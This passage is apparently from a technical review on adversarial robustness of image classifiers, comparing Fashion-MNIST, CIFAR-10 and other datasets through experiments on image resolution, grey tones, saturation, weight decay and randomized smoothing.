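
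Some of the missing data can be unlabeled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into two parts, one from wrong predictions and one from predictions that change when the picture changes slightly. The second part can be reduced with unlabeled pictures, and a training method based on this improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. More data is not certain to help, however. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites an earlier proof that additional examples can widen the performance gap between a robust model and an ordinary one.

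Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network relies less on any one of them. On house numbers, the gap in robust accuracy between training and test pictures fell from 25.7 points to 6.5. Most of this came from a fall on the training pictures, from 79.9% to 64.4%, while robust accuracy on test pictures rose by only 3.7 points, to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, dropout left robust accuracy on test pictures almost unchanged, but with TRADES, a training method that penalises a network when small changes to a picture alter its output, it rose by 3.7 points, to 52.3%.

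### Useful but fragile patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that standard datasets are full of patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people and can be erased by an attacker. If a network relies on these patterns because they are predictive, more data would not help.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the finding, stresses that the patterns also help to classify pictures a network has never seen. They are therefore more than accidents of one training set. If networks with different designs learn the same patterns, that would explain why an adversarial example made for one often fools another.

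Bhagoji and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from data with normally distributed noise. If the classes differ in some value by less than the attacker can change it, the attacker can remove the difference, so the value is useful only when there is no attack.

For example, suppose that one pixel value averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other, while each of 400 other values averages 0.1 and −0.1, all with noise of standard deviation 1. (Real pixel values lie between 0 and 1.) A classifier that uses only the first value is right 97.7% of the time. A second classifier, which weights all 401 values by how much their averages differ between the classes, is right 99.8% of the time, so ordinary training should produce the second one. If an attacker changes every value by 0.2, accuracy drops to 44% for the second classifier but only to 96.4% for the first.

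The theory may explain the gap between the datasets. A Fashion-MNIST picture is mostly an outline and broad areas of grey. A sneaker's outline is a strong clue to its class, and a small change can't hide it. On CIFAR-10's more varied photographs, a network may gain more from faint textures. Testing this conjecture would require measuring how accurate a network can be on each dataset using fragile patterns alone.

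In the example, accuracy and robustness conflict because the best classifier for clean data performs poorly under attack. Yang and colleagues reject the idea that image classification must involve such a trade-off. They argue that theoretical examples of one rely on overlapping classes, whereas they measured real classes and found them well separated.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because overlapping classes can also appear well separated in a sample. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the two classes with 401 values, even the closest pair with different labels will typically differ by about 2.8 in at least one value. By Yang and colleagues' test, this would suggest that a perfect classifier could withstand changes of 1.4, but the best possible accuracy under such an attack is about 73%. Real photographs may overlap much less, since people can name almost all of them, but the distances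 between sampled pictures don't establish that.

### A classifier that exists but cannot be learned

Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, finding it may take more data or computing than is practical. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that the existence of a robust and accurate classifier does not guarantee that one can be learned, even when ordinary classifiers are easy to learn. Its "No Free Robustness" theorem concerns a family of problems in which the sign of one input value gives the label, so a simple learning method finds a linear classifier with perfect accuracy on test data. Each problem also has a classifier with perfect robust accuracy.

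A small example shows how learning can still fail. Suppose each picture has one faint pixel whose sign gives the label, along with twenty pixels that are each black or white. An arbitrary table assigns a label to each pattern of the twenty, and that label always matches the one given by the faint pixel. An attacker can flip the faint pixel's sign but can't turn black into white, so a classifier that looks up the label in the table is perfectly robust. The table has 2²⁰ entries, about a million, so 60,000 training examples cover at most 6% of them. Once the faint pixel is unreliable, a learner can only guess the rest.

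Computing time can be an obstacle even when data are plentiful. Bhagoji and colleagues cite a proof by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn that for some classification tasks, no algorithm that learns from averages over the data, rather than from individual examples, can efficiently learn a robust classifier. Mahloujifar and colleagues likewise caution about their own estimates that finding a classifier with the errors they describe might be infeasible, or at least much harder than showing that those errors are possible.

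Photographs are probably not as hard to learn as an arbitrary table. People learn to recognise cats without seeing every possible cat, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46% to 71% between 2017 and 2023, even though the attacks used to measure it became stronger. The early networks were therefore well short of what training could achieve. We cannot tell from this progress how much of the remaining 29% a better method could recover, or whether the same effort on Fashion-MNIST would leave the gap between clothing and photographs as wide.

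## What changes when only the resolution varies

When the same pictures have more pixels, attackers can usually fool a network with a smaller change to each pixel value, although the total change, measured by its ℓ2 norm, often grows. The effect varies widely between tasks and training methods, and in one experiment on enlarged digits, a penalty on large weights removed the effect. If vulnerability increased with resolution at the rate measured on food photographs, resolution would explain only a small part of the difference in vulnerability between Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

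### A baseline for comparing resolutions

Shafahi and colleagues proved that when a picture is enlarged by copying its pixels, the best possible classifier tolerates the same MSE as on the original. Constant MSE is therefore the right baseline when the extra pixels add no information. Comparing ℓ2 sizes instead would make the enlarged pictures seem more robust.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) constructs a classifier that meets this baseline. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise in each pixel value has standard deviation σ, the most common label appears with probability at least p, and no other label appears with probability above q. No change with an ℓ2 size below

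σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can then alter the answer. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.32.

For pictures twice as wide, the classifier first averages each two-by-two block into one pixel. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so noise of 2σ on the large picture becomes noise of σ on the small one. The probabilities p and q stay the same while the noise on the large picture doubles, so the guaranteed distance doubles. Like the averaging argument for copied pixels, this applies to real photographs.

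Trained networks may not fully benefit from this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) calls the averaging set-up artificial and reports that, at the same noise level, guaranteed distances on ImageNet were not much larger than on CIFAR-10. In the 2019 tests, the best noise setting guaranteed correct answers for 22% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 distance of 1, and for 19% of ImageNet images at a distance of 2. ImageNet crops are seven times as wide, so under the baseline the ImageNet distance would be near 7. But ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes, so this comparison changes much more than resolution.

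Enlarging a colour picture from 64×64 to 400×400 multiplies the number of pixel values by 39. Under the baseline, the MSE of the smallest successful attack stays the same and its ℓ2 size grows 6.25-fold. The √n rule from the pixel-count view predicts instead that the ℓ2 size stays the same and the MSE falls 39-fold.

### The same photographs at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They took the three collections from their localisation study and shrank the high-resolution originals to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400 pixels. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten image generators, and the classifier must name the generator that made each one.

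The team trained four kinds of network: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier attached to CLIP's image encoder. They trained each kind without a defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of every input, and with a denoising step. Combining four networks, four defence settings, four image sizes and three datasets gave 192 models, each trained on pictures of a single size.

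The attack was PGD with a perturbation budget too large to constrain it. It stopped as soon as the predicted label changed, and the team tuned the step size to keep the perturbation small. For each model, they then found the MSE within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the correctly classified pictures. The table gives this threshold, in millionths, for the most robust model at each image size.

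| Dataset | MSE at 64×64 | MSE at 400×400 | Fall | ℓ2 size at 64×64 | ℓ2 size at 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | 316 | 56.8 | 5.6-fold | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| VegSeed | 667 | 43.2 | 15-fold | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 3.1 | 23-fold | 0.93 | 1.2 |

The curves for other success rates moved in the same direction, so the result does not depend on the choice of 90%. On Food-30, the threshold fell with every increase in image size for all 16 combinations of network and defence. The total fall ranged from 5-fold to 28-fold, between the baseline of no change and the 39-fold fall predicted by the √n rule.

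The other two rows are harder to interpret because the most robust model was not always the same one. On VegSeed, an adversarially trained EfficientNet was the most robust at 64×64, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at the larger sizes. As resolution increased, EfficientNet's threshold fell 30-fold, while ResNet-50's fell less than sixfold. The choice of network therefore mattered about as much as the choice of dataset.

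### From MSE to ℓ2

In ℓ2 norm, the Food-30 threshold is √(12,288 × 0.000316) = 1.97 at 64×64 and √(480,000 × 0.0000568) = 5.22 at 400×400. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust model at all four sizes, so the results in the table are all for that design.

| Picture size | MSE (millionths) | Change per pixel value | ℓ2 size | ℓ2 size if the MSE had stayed at 316 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
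| 64×64 | 316 | 4.5/255 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 128×128 | 149 | 3.1/255 | 2.71 | 3.9 |
| 256×256 | 86.5 | 2.4/255 | 4.12 | 7.9 |
| 400×400 | 56.8 | 1.9/255 | 5.22 | 12.3 |

An attacker has to change a 400×400 picture more than two and a half times as much as a 64×64 one, measured in ℓ2 distance. The last column shows why it would be misleading to conclude from this that higher resolution makes food photographs safer. A classifier that averaged each 256×256 photograph down to 64×64 and then used the robust 64×64 network should tolerate an ℓ2 change of about 7.9. The network trained at 256×256 tolerated about half as much.

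The larger photographs contain nearly everything that the small ones do, so a classifier trained on them need not be more fragile per pixel value. The loss of robustness comes from what the larger network learned to respond to. This is evidence for the view that training fails to find robust classifiers that exist, and against a strong form of the pixel-count view, in which extra pixels make greater fragility unavoidable.

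The comparison is slightly unfair to the larger network, because the classifier that shrinks its input would also have the 64×64 network's lower clean accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that at very small budgets, models for larger pictures may keep a higher robust accuracy because their clean accuracy is higher to begin with. The larger network may lose some of its robustness because it uses detail that helps on ordinary pictures.

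Adversarial training may also have favoured the small pictures. Each training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If that is the ℓ2 length of a step, as in the usual ℓ2 version of PGD, no training picture moved further than 2, whatever its resolution. A change of length 2 has an MSE of 326 millionths at 64×64 but only 8 millionths at 400×400, so the networks for large pictures would have been trained on much weaker attacks per pixel value. This can't explain why the thresholds of undefended networks also fell on Food-30, eightfold for ResNet-50 and 28-fold for MobileNet. MobileNet's fall is close to the √n rule, since its ℓ2 tolerance grew only from 0.39 to 0.46.

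### When the detail itself is fragile

The MSE threshold fell most steeply for the generated pictures. It fell by more than 39-fold for seven of the 16 combinations, all of which used MobileNet or ResNet-50. For the adversarially trained MobileNet, it fell 342-fold, and the ℓ2 tolerance dropped from 0.93 to 0.32. This model was therefore easier to attack on larger pictures by either measure, which neither the baseline nor the √n rule predicts.

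Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when a classifier relies on weak cues. Two image generators can draw the same scene from the same prompt, so a network that has to tell their pictures apart probably uses faint traces in the texture. Shrinking a picture to 64×64 removes much of that texture, leaving the network with coarser cues. At 400×400 the traces survive, and a tiny change to the picture can imitate or erase them. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of useful but fragile patterns better than any account based on pixel count alone.

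Some of these changes are too small to matter if the attacker has to save the picture as an ordinary image file. For the undefended ResNet-50 at 400×400, the threshold spread evenly is a change of 0.06/255 per pixel value, which is too small for an 8-bit file to store.

The team also ran targeted attacks, in which the network has to give one particular wrong answer, and these also became easier at higher resolution. On Food-30, a targeted attack needed on average 3.6 times the MSE of an untargeted one at 64×64 and 2.6 times at 400×400. On ResynthDB, the ratio fell from 3.5 to 2.3 and then rose to 3.9. The researchers proved that if every label keeps at least a fixed share of the cube of possible images, the extra perturbation a targeted attack needs becomes negligible as the number of pixels grows. But the proof, like the theorem it extends, gives no guarantee for classes as tightly localised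 as the ones they measured.

### Clothing at 14, 28 and 56 pixels

Pan and Zufelt resized Fashion-MNIST images to 14×14 and 56×56 by interpolation, trained a small convolutional network at each size and at the original 28×28, and attacked all three networks with FGSM, iterated FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. They used the same ℓ∞ budgets at every size, from 2/255 to 16/255, which matches the constant-MSE baseline.

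Undefended networks were more vulnerable on larger pictures, for both Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. The 14×14 networks did best in every test but one. To explain this, Pan and Zufelt suggest that a network may overfit simple pictures when they have many pixels, and that a larger picture gives the attacker more values to change.

The step from 28×28 to 56×56 is the more informative one, because interpolation adds no detail. A network that averaged the pixels back to 28×28 would have lost almost nothing, so the extra vulnerability must come from training or from the network's design. The design may have contributed, because the network handled different image sizes by max-pooling over areas that grew with the image. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each area, so it does not average out an attacker's changes.

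Pan and Zufelt then added two defences that smooth the picture before classification: JPEG compression and total variance minimisation (TVM), which rebuilds the picture with less fine variation. Larger clothing pictures now tended to be more robust at small budgets. Smoothing a 14×14 picture destroys features the network needs, and for budgets up to 8/255 TVM did more damage at that size than the attack did. At 16/255 the order reversed again for every attack except DeepFool, with the 56×56 networks doing much worse than the 14×14 ones.

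These defended results are less reliable than the undefended ones. Against DeepFool, the defences restored nearly all of the original accuracy at every budget. DeepFool moves an image just across the decision boundary, so almost any later processing can move it back. An attacker who planned for the compression would probably do better.

On CIFAR-100, the original 32×32 images were more robust than versions at 16×16 or 64×64 for every attack and budget. Pan and Zufelt call this a "sweet spot". CIFAR-100 has groups of similar classes, such as beavers, otters and seals, and only 500 training photographs per class. Halving the width removes details that distinguish these animals, while doubling it only gives the attacker more pixels.

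Their other two datasets provide weaker evidence about resolution. On CIFAR-10, no network trained from scratch at a new size got above 65% clean accuracy, so they initialized the new networks with the weights of the 32×32 network. The new networks may therefore have stayed adapted to the original size. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack without a defence was at most 3.1% at 56×56, 112×112 and 224×224, too low to show a trend.

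### Why very small pictures can also do worse

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* reports a similar curve for other datasets. Its resizing experiment covered MNIST, house numbers and CIFAR-10, with networks of one, three and seven convolutional layers respectively.

Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but the smallest images were also less robust than slightly larger ones under FGSM, a randomised version of FGSM, and PGD. The 2019 study attributes this to overfitting, since clean accuracy also fell at those sizes. A loss of detail could have the same effect. The study counts only correctly classified images, but when two classes look alike in a tiny image, even those are likely to lie near the decision boundary.

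Carlini and Wagner's attack was the exception, with no such drop for the smallest images. The attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so the share of images still classified correctly depends partly on how long the search runs. This makes its curve hard to compare with the others.

Enlarging and shrinking images test different things. Enlarging a picture by copying or interpolating pixels leaves its information unchanged, so any loss of robustness comes from the classifier. Shrinking a detailed photograph removes useful detail, which brings the classes closer together, but it also removes fragile detail that an attacker could exploit. Which effect is larger depends on the task. Seeds remain recognisable at 64×64, but CIFAR-100's animals apparently become harder to recognise at 16×16.

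Changing the resolution also changes how much of the picture a fixed-width filter covers. A filter three pixels wide covers about a tenth of the width of a 32×32 picture but less than a hundredth of a 400×400 one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected for this, while Shafahi and colleagues and Haldar and colleagues did not. Pre-trained networks such as ResNet-50 were also trained at one resolution, so they may perform worse at another size for reasons unrelated to the number of pixels.

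Perturbation budgets are the third source of disagreement. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) resized CIFAR-10 to 32×32, 48×48 and 64×64 and raised the ℓ2 training budget with the width, from 0.435 to 0.6525 and 0.87. Each budget equals 2/255 per pixel value, so the MSE was the same at every size. If the budget had stayed at 0.435, the training perturbations at 64×64 would have been half as large per pixel value.

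### More pixels for the attacker, but the same network

Keeping the network fixed can separate the effect of the attacker's freedom from that of the network's training. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) did this with detectors that judge whether a picture belongs to a familiar dataset. The underlying network required 384×384 inputs, so the researchers enlarged the 32×32 CIFAR pictures and let the attacker change either the small picture or the enlarged one. At a given strength, attacks on the small picture did less damage.

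With perfect attacks, the opposite result would have been very unlikely, because an attacker at 384×384 can make every change available on the small picture and many more. Any change to the small picture can be enlarged along with it, and if the enlargement simply copies pixels, the change to each pixel value stays the same size.

A linear approximation shows how much this freedom could strengthen the attack. At 384×384 the attacker can follow the sign of the gradient at every pixel, but at 32×32 each value controls a block of 144 pixels that must move together. If the gradient's signs within a block were random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and their sum would be about √144 = 12 times a typical entry instead of 144 times, making the attack on the small picture 12 times weaker. This is the √n rule again, but here it follows from the attacker's control over the picture, not from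 retraining the network. Real gradients are probably less random, and interpolation blurs the blocks, so the true factor should be smaller.

The CLIP models in the 2026 experiments resize every picture to 224×224, so the encoder always receives 150,528 values. On Food-30, the undefended CLIP model's MSE threshold still fell 6.5-fold as the pictures grew from 64×64 to 400×400, so the size of the network's own input can't explain the drop. The larger pictures may have given the attacker finer control before the resizing, or given the classifier more fragile detail to use, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

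Limiting what an attacker can control does not make a fragile network safe. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) shrank each picture and enlarged it back to its original size before passing it to an ImageNet network. This blocked part of the attacks designed for the original network, but making those attacks larger restored their effect. The network remained just as vulnerable in the directions that survived the shrinking, and an attacker could search those directions directly. The averaging argument implies only that a classifier keeps whatever robustness it has on the small picture, and this network had little.

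### Training that removes the effect

If extra pixels do harm only because training lets a network respond to them badly, better training should remove the harm. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested this on MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56, 84×84 and 112×112. They suspected two parts of ordinary training, batch normalisation and weight decay. Batch normalisation speeds up training by rescaling the signals inside a network using their average and spread over a batch of training images. Weight decay penalises large weights, and practitioners often weaken it when they use batch normalisation.

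The table gives the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers under 100 steps of iterated FGSM. The budget was 0.1 on pixel values rescaled to have a variance of 1.

| Digit size | Plain | Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | – | – |
| 56×56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84×84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Batch normalisation made the network far less robust at every size, but the network without it also became less robust as the digits grew. Adding weight decay to the network without batch normalisation stopped this decline. Its accuracy under attack was then the same at 56×56 and 84×84, and much higher than that of the network without weight decay at 28×28. Weight decay lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points at 56×56 and 1.3 points at 84×84.

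Galloway and colleagues found the same result with a linear classifier over a wider range of resolutions. After they adjusted the strength of the penalty to the image size, the classifier's accuracy under attack at 56×56, 84×84 and 112×112 stayed within about 4% of its value at 28×28. They conclude that input dimension and vulnerability have no inherent relationship, and that batch normalisation had distorted Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' earlier results.

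The first conclusion is well supported for enlarged digits, and it agrees with the results from Tanay and Griffin's regularised classifiers. The second is only partly right, because the plain network declined even without batch normalisation. The experiment also did not include photographs. A network might need some of the sensitive directions that weight decay suppresses to classify photographs, so weight decay could reduce accuracy much more there.

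Adversarial training gives conflicting results. It nearly removed the effect in tests on enlarged pictures by Shafahi and colleagues and by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, but in the 2026 experiments adversarially trained ResNet-50s still lost robustness per pixel value as food photographs gained real detail. One explanation is the possible cap on the ℓ2 size of the training attacks, and another is fragile detail that enlarged pictures lack. Repeating the experiments with the budget for training attacks held constant per pixel value would help decide between them.

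*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) shows that increasing resolution does not always reduce robustness. Its networks were trained on 224×224 photographs and tested at sizes from 192×192 to 384×384. For every ℓ∞ budget, robust accuracy peaked at 256×256 or 288×288, above the training size. At 256×256, the best network reached 76.9% accuracy on clean photographs and 57.3% under attack, both records at the time.

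The budget per pixel value was the same at every test size, so by the constant-MSE baseline these networks became more robust with more pixels. The gain stopped at 288×288, possibly because objects in larger pictures no longer matched the scale the network had learned. The experiment changed only the test pictures, not the trained weights, so it does not show how training at a higher resolution would affect robustness. But it does rule out any law in which robustness per pixel value falls whenever n rises.

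### How much of the clothing gap resolution could explain

CIFAR-10 images have 3.9 times as many values as Fashion-MNIST images. If vulnerability changed with the number of values as it did for the most robust Food-30 models, this difference would lower the MSE of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.9. Under the full √n rule, the factor would be 3.9. Even with the steepest fall in the 2026 experiments, for the adversarially trained MobileNet on generated pictures, it would be only about 9.

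The MSE was 14 to 55 times as large on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10 for ordinary networks, and 37 times as large after adversarial training. Applying the rate from the food photographs to small pictures of clothing gives only a rough estimate, but it falls far short of these differences. The true shortfall may be larger, because CIFAR-10's photographs are only four pixels wider than the clothing pictures. Most of their extra values come from colour, which none of the resolution experiments added or removed.

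## What changes when image size is fixed and content varies

Datasets with the same number of pixels can still differ widely in robustness. Shafahi and colleagues found such a difference between 56×56 digits and CIFAR-10, but digits and photographs differ in almost everything except size. In experiments that change fewer things at once, much of the difference comes from pixel values. After adversarial training, networks resist attacks well on pictures that are nearly black and white, and less well when intermediate shades distinguish the classes. Robustness also depends on what the network has to recognise, even when the pictures stay the same.

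### Digits and clothing at 28×28

The table compares accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which have the same image format, at equal ℓ∞ budgets. The figures for training on PGD examples come from *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019). Those for undefended networks at a budget of 0.3 come from *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (2023). All the results at 0.1 come from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, which used the same network design for both datasets.

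| Training | Budget | Attack | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | FGSM | 98.9% | 50.0% | 90.6% | 22.0% |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | PGD | 98.9% | 18.3% | 90.6% | 18.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | PGD | 99.2% | 1.2% | 92.1% | 29.3% |
| Provable defence | 0.1 | PGD | 98.2% | 95.9% | 78.3% | 68.4% |
| Provable defence | 0.1 | Any (guaranteed minimum) | 98.2% | 94.2% | 78.3% | 65.5% |
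| PGD examples | 0.3 | PGD | 99.2% | 95.1% | 81.2% | 65.3% |

Undefended networks show no consistent difference in robustness between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. PGD reduced accuracy to 18% on both datasets, while FGSM with the same budget left accuracy much higher on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST. FGSM missed nearly two-fifths of the errors that PGD found on MNIST, but only about a twentieth of those on Fashion-MNIST. Chowdhury's FGSM results, which show slightly higher robustness on MNIST, could overstate it for the same reason.

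At a budget of 0.3, the clothing network had 29% accuracy and the digit network had 1%, probably because the attack on clothing was too weak. In the 2020 bit-plane paper, PGD brought accuracy on Fashion-MNIST close to zero with a budget of only 0.1.

The provably defended MNIST network classifies at least 94.2% of the test digits correctly under any attack within 0.1, while PGD lowered the accuracy of its Fashion-MNIST counterpart to 68.4%. The true difference is therefore at least 25.8 points, regardless of how strong the PGD attack was. Clean accuracy was already 20 points lower on Fashion-MNIST, which accounts for most of that difference.

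Ding and colleagues' 30-point gap has no such guarantee. Stronger attacks would probably lower both figures, as Square Attack did for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. PGD can also greatly overestimate the robustness of Fashion-MNIST networks. In *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020) trained Fashion-MNIST networks on two variants of FGSM with perturbations of up to 4/255. The networks kept 58% and 64% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, but only 2% and 3% under an attack that does not use the network's gradient. Their training had masked the gradients that PGD relies on, a fault that training on PGD examples usually avoids.

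### Shirts, coats and shades of grey

Clothing classes overlap far more than digit classes do. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) attributes Fashion-MNIST's difficulty mainly to similar-looking classes, and its network often misclassified shirts as T-shirts, coats, pullovers and dresses.

This overlap also helps attackers, because a weak boundary between two similar classes can weaken the whole classifier. *An Ensemble Approach Towards Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a classifier made of smaller ones that each compare two classes. An attack on the one that compares pullovers with coats produced 949 adversarial examples, and the full ten-class classifier also misclassified 850 of them.

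Grey tones are the other likely reason for the gap. According to Schmidt and colleagues, rounding each pixel to black or white protects digits from small attacks. The same rounding would destroy a pullover's shading.

Class overlap and grey tones can together make a network more vulnerable. Suppose a shirt differs from a pullover only in a row of buttons 0.2 brighter than the fabric. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can erase the buttons from the shirt or paint them onto the pullover, so a robust network cannot use them to tell the two apart. This is consistent with Ding and colleagues' tests, in which adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 81.2% on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 99.3% to 99.2% on MNIST.

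Ding and colleagues ran another experiment that helps to separate the two explanations. They applied an edge detector to the clothing pictures, which left white outlines on black. The outlines were harder to classify than the full pictures, with 88.3% accuracy after ordinary training, so the classes overlapped at least as much as before. A network trained on PGD examples was 87.2% accurate on clean outlines and 86.6% accurate under attack. The attack lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points, compared with 15.9 points on the full pictures. Without grey tones, class overlap still caused ordinary mistakes, but the attack added very few.

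The high score on outlines does not depend on how strong an attack PGD is. The outlines have only two levels, so an ordinary network with a rounding step in front would keep its 88.3% accuracy under every attack at a budget of 0.3. This protection applies only if the attacker changes the finished outlines. An attacker who changed the clothing picture before the edge detector ran might add or remove whole edges.

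Black-and-white digits allow a rough estimate of how much each factor contributes. When Ding and colleagues rounded MNIST's pixel values to 0 or 1, robust accuracy was 98.1%, 11.5 points higher than on the clothing outlines. Neither set has grey tones, so the difference comes from harder shapes and overlapping classes. The gap between the original datasets is 29.8 points, which leaves about 18 for the grey tones. The estimate probably overstates the effect of overlap, because edge detection discards details that help distinguish clothes.

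### The same pictures with different pixel values

Ding and colleagues also changed the pixel values of MNIST and CIFAR-10 while keeping the pictures recognisable. They made digits greyer by replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbours wherever that average was brighter. This surrounds every stroke with a grey halo, which widens as the averaging covers more pixels.

They made photographs starker by saturation, which pushes every pixel value x away from middle grey:

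½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

Level p = 2 leaves the photograph unchanged. Higher levels push pixel values towards 0 or 1, so 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4, 0.83 at level 8 and 0.91 at level 16. At an infinite level, every value becomes 0 or 1. Level 1 pulls values towards middle grey, so 0.6 becomes 0.52.

The team trained new networks for each version and tested them on pictures of the same kind. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for photographs.

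| Images | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed with a filter of width 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed with a filter of width 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
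| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, infinite level | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Smoothing the digits hardly changed the accuracy of ordinary networks, so the classes remained easy to tell apart. But robust accuracy fell by 12 points, about two-fifths of the gap between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Grey tones can therefore reduce robustness even when classes overlap little, although a wide halo around the strokes also fills the loops and gaps that distinguish some digits.

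The change on photographs was larger. At level 8, ordinary accuracy was within two points of the original, but robust accuracy had risen from 43% to 78%. The labels, the number of pixel values (3,072) and the network design were the same. Saturation is reversible at finite levels, so it also leaves the true intrinsic dimension unchanged. Neither pixel count nor the dimension gap can therefore explain the 35-point rise.

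The formula suggests an explanation. In the original photographs, an attacker has to change a pixel value of 0.55 by about 13/255 to push it across middle grey. At level 8 the same pixel has a value of 0.78, and the change needed is about 72/255, nine times the budget. The attacker gains some power over the brightest pixels, since lowering a white one by 8/255 has the same effect as lowering it by 29/255 in the original. But small changes can no longer push many pixels across middle grey.

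From saturation level 8 onwards, PGD-trained networks classified about 80% of clean photographs correctly, and only slightly fewer under attack. An ordinary network trained on the fully saturated photographs, which keep only the pattern of light and dark in each colour, reached 80.3%. The PGD-trained networks may rely on that pattern and ignore finer differences in tone, which help an ordinary network reach 93% at level 8.

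Ding and colleagues also varied the size of the network. On the original CIFAR-10, making the channels of their medium network four times as wide raised robust accuracy on training photographs from 50.4% to 90.3%, but lowered it on test photographs from 45.5% to 43.2%. At saturation level 8, the same widening raised robust accuracy on test photographs from 74.9% to 78.1%. Saturation evidently helped robustness carry over to new photographs. Poor carry-over was the main weakness of the CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues trained.

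### Room to move and distance between classes

Saturation leaves the attacker less room because it puts more pixel values at the limits of their range. The loss sounds enormous when measured as volume, since full saturation shrinks the set of permitted changes to a CIFAR-10 photograph by a factor of about 2²⁹⁹⁰.

To test whether this protects the networks, Ding and colleagues let PGD push pixel values below 0 and above 1. Robust accuracy fell only from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original photographs and from 79.7% to 79.4% on the fully saturated ones. The largest drop, on black-and-white digits, was two percentage points. The limit that Fashion-MNIST's black background places on the attacker therefore probably gives an adversarially trained network little protection, although the team did not run this test on clothing images.

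Saturation also moves pictures of different classes farther apart. Ding and colleagues measured the average ℓ2 distance from pictures near the edge of a class to their closest neighbours in other classes, and found that robust accuracy rose with it. To check whether distance was the cause, they reduced the contrast of ordinary and black-and-white digits until the distances matched those of smoothed digits. With the distance matched at 6.85, robust accuracy still differed, at 89.6% for smoothed digits, 94.9% for ordinary ones and 98.5% for black-and-white ones.

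Rounding can explain why the black-and-white digits did so well. To reach that distance, the team had multiplied their contrast by 0.79, so the dark and light values were 0.79 apart. A network could still distinguish the two values after any change smaller than 0.395, and the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3. Rounding would have failed if the team had reduced the contrast below 0.6. The average distance between classes is not enough to determine whether a set of pictures is above or below such a threshold.

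### Contrast and the size of the budget

Pan and Zufelt trained networks at half, normal and double contrast and used the same four attacks as in their resolution tests. Clean accuracy on MNIST was almost the same at all three settings (98.0%, 98.3% and 98.4%).

Undefended networks for low-contrast digits were less robust under every attack. Their accuracy was about 7 to 8 points below that of the other networks at 2/255, and the difference grew to 33 points for FGSM at 16/255. At the smallest budget, doubling the contrast raised accuracy about 2 to 4 points above the normal setting. Pan and Zufelt describe the results on Fashion-MNIST as very similar.

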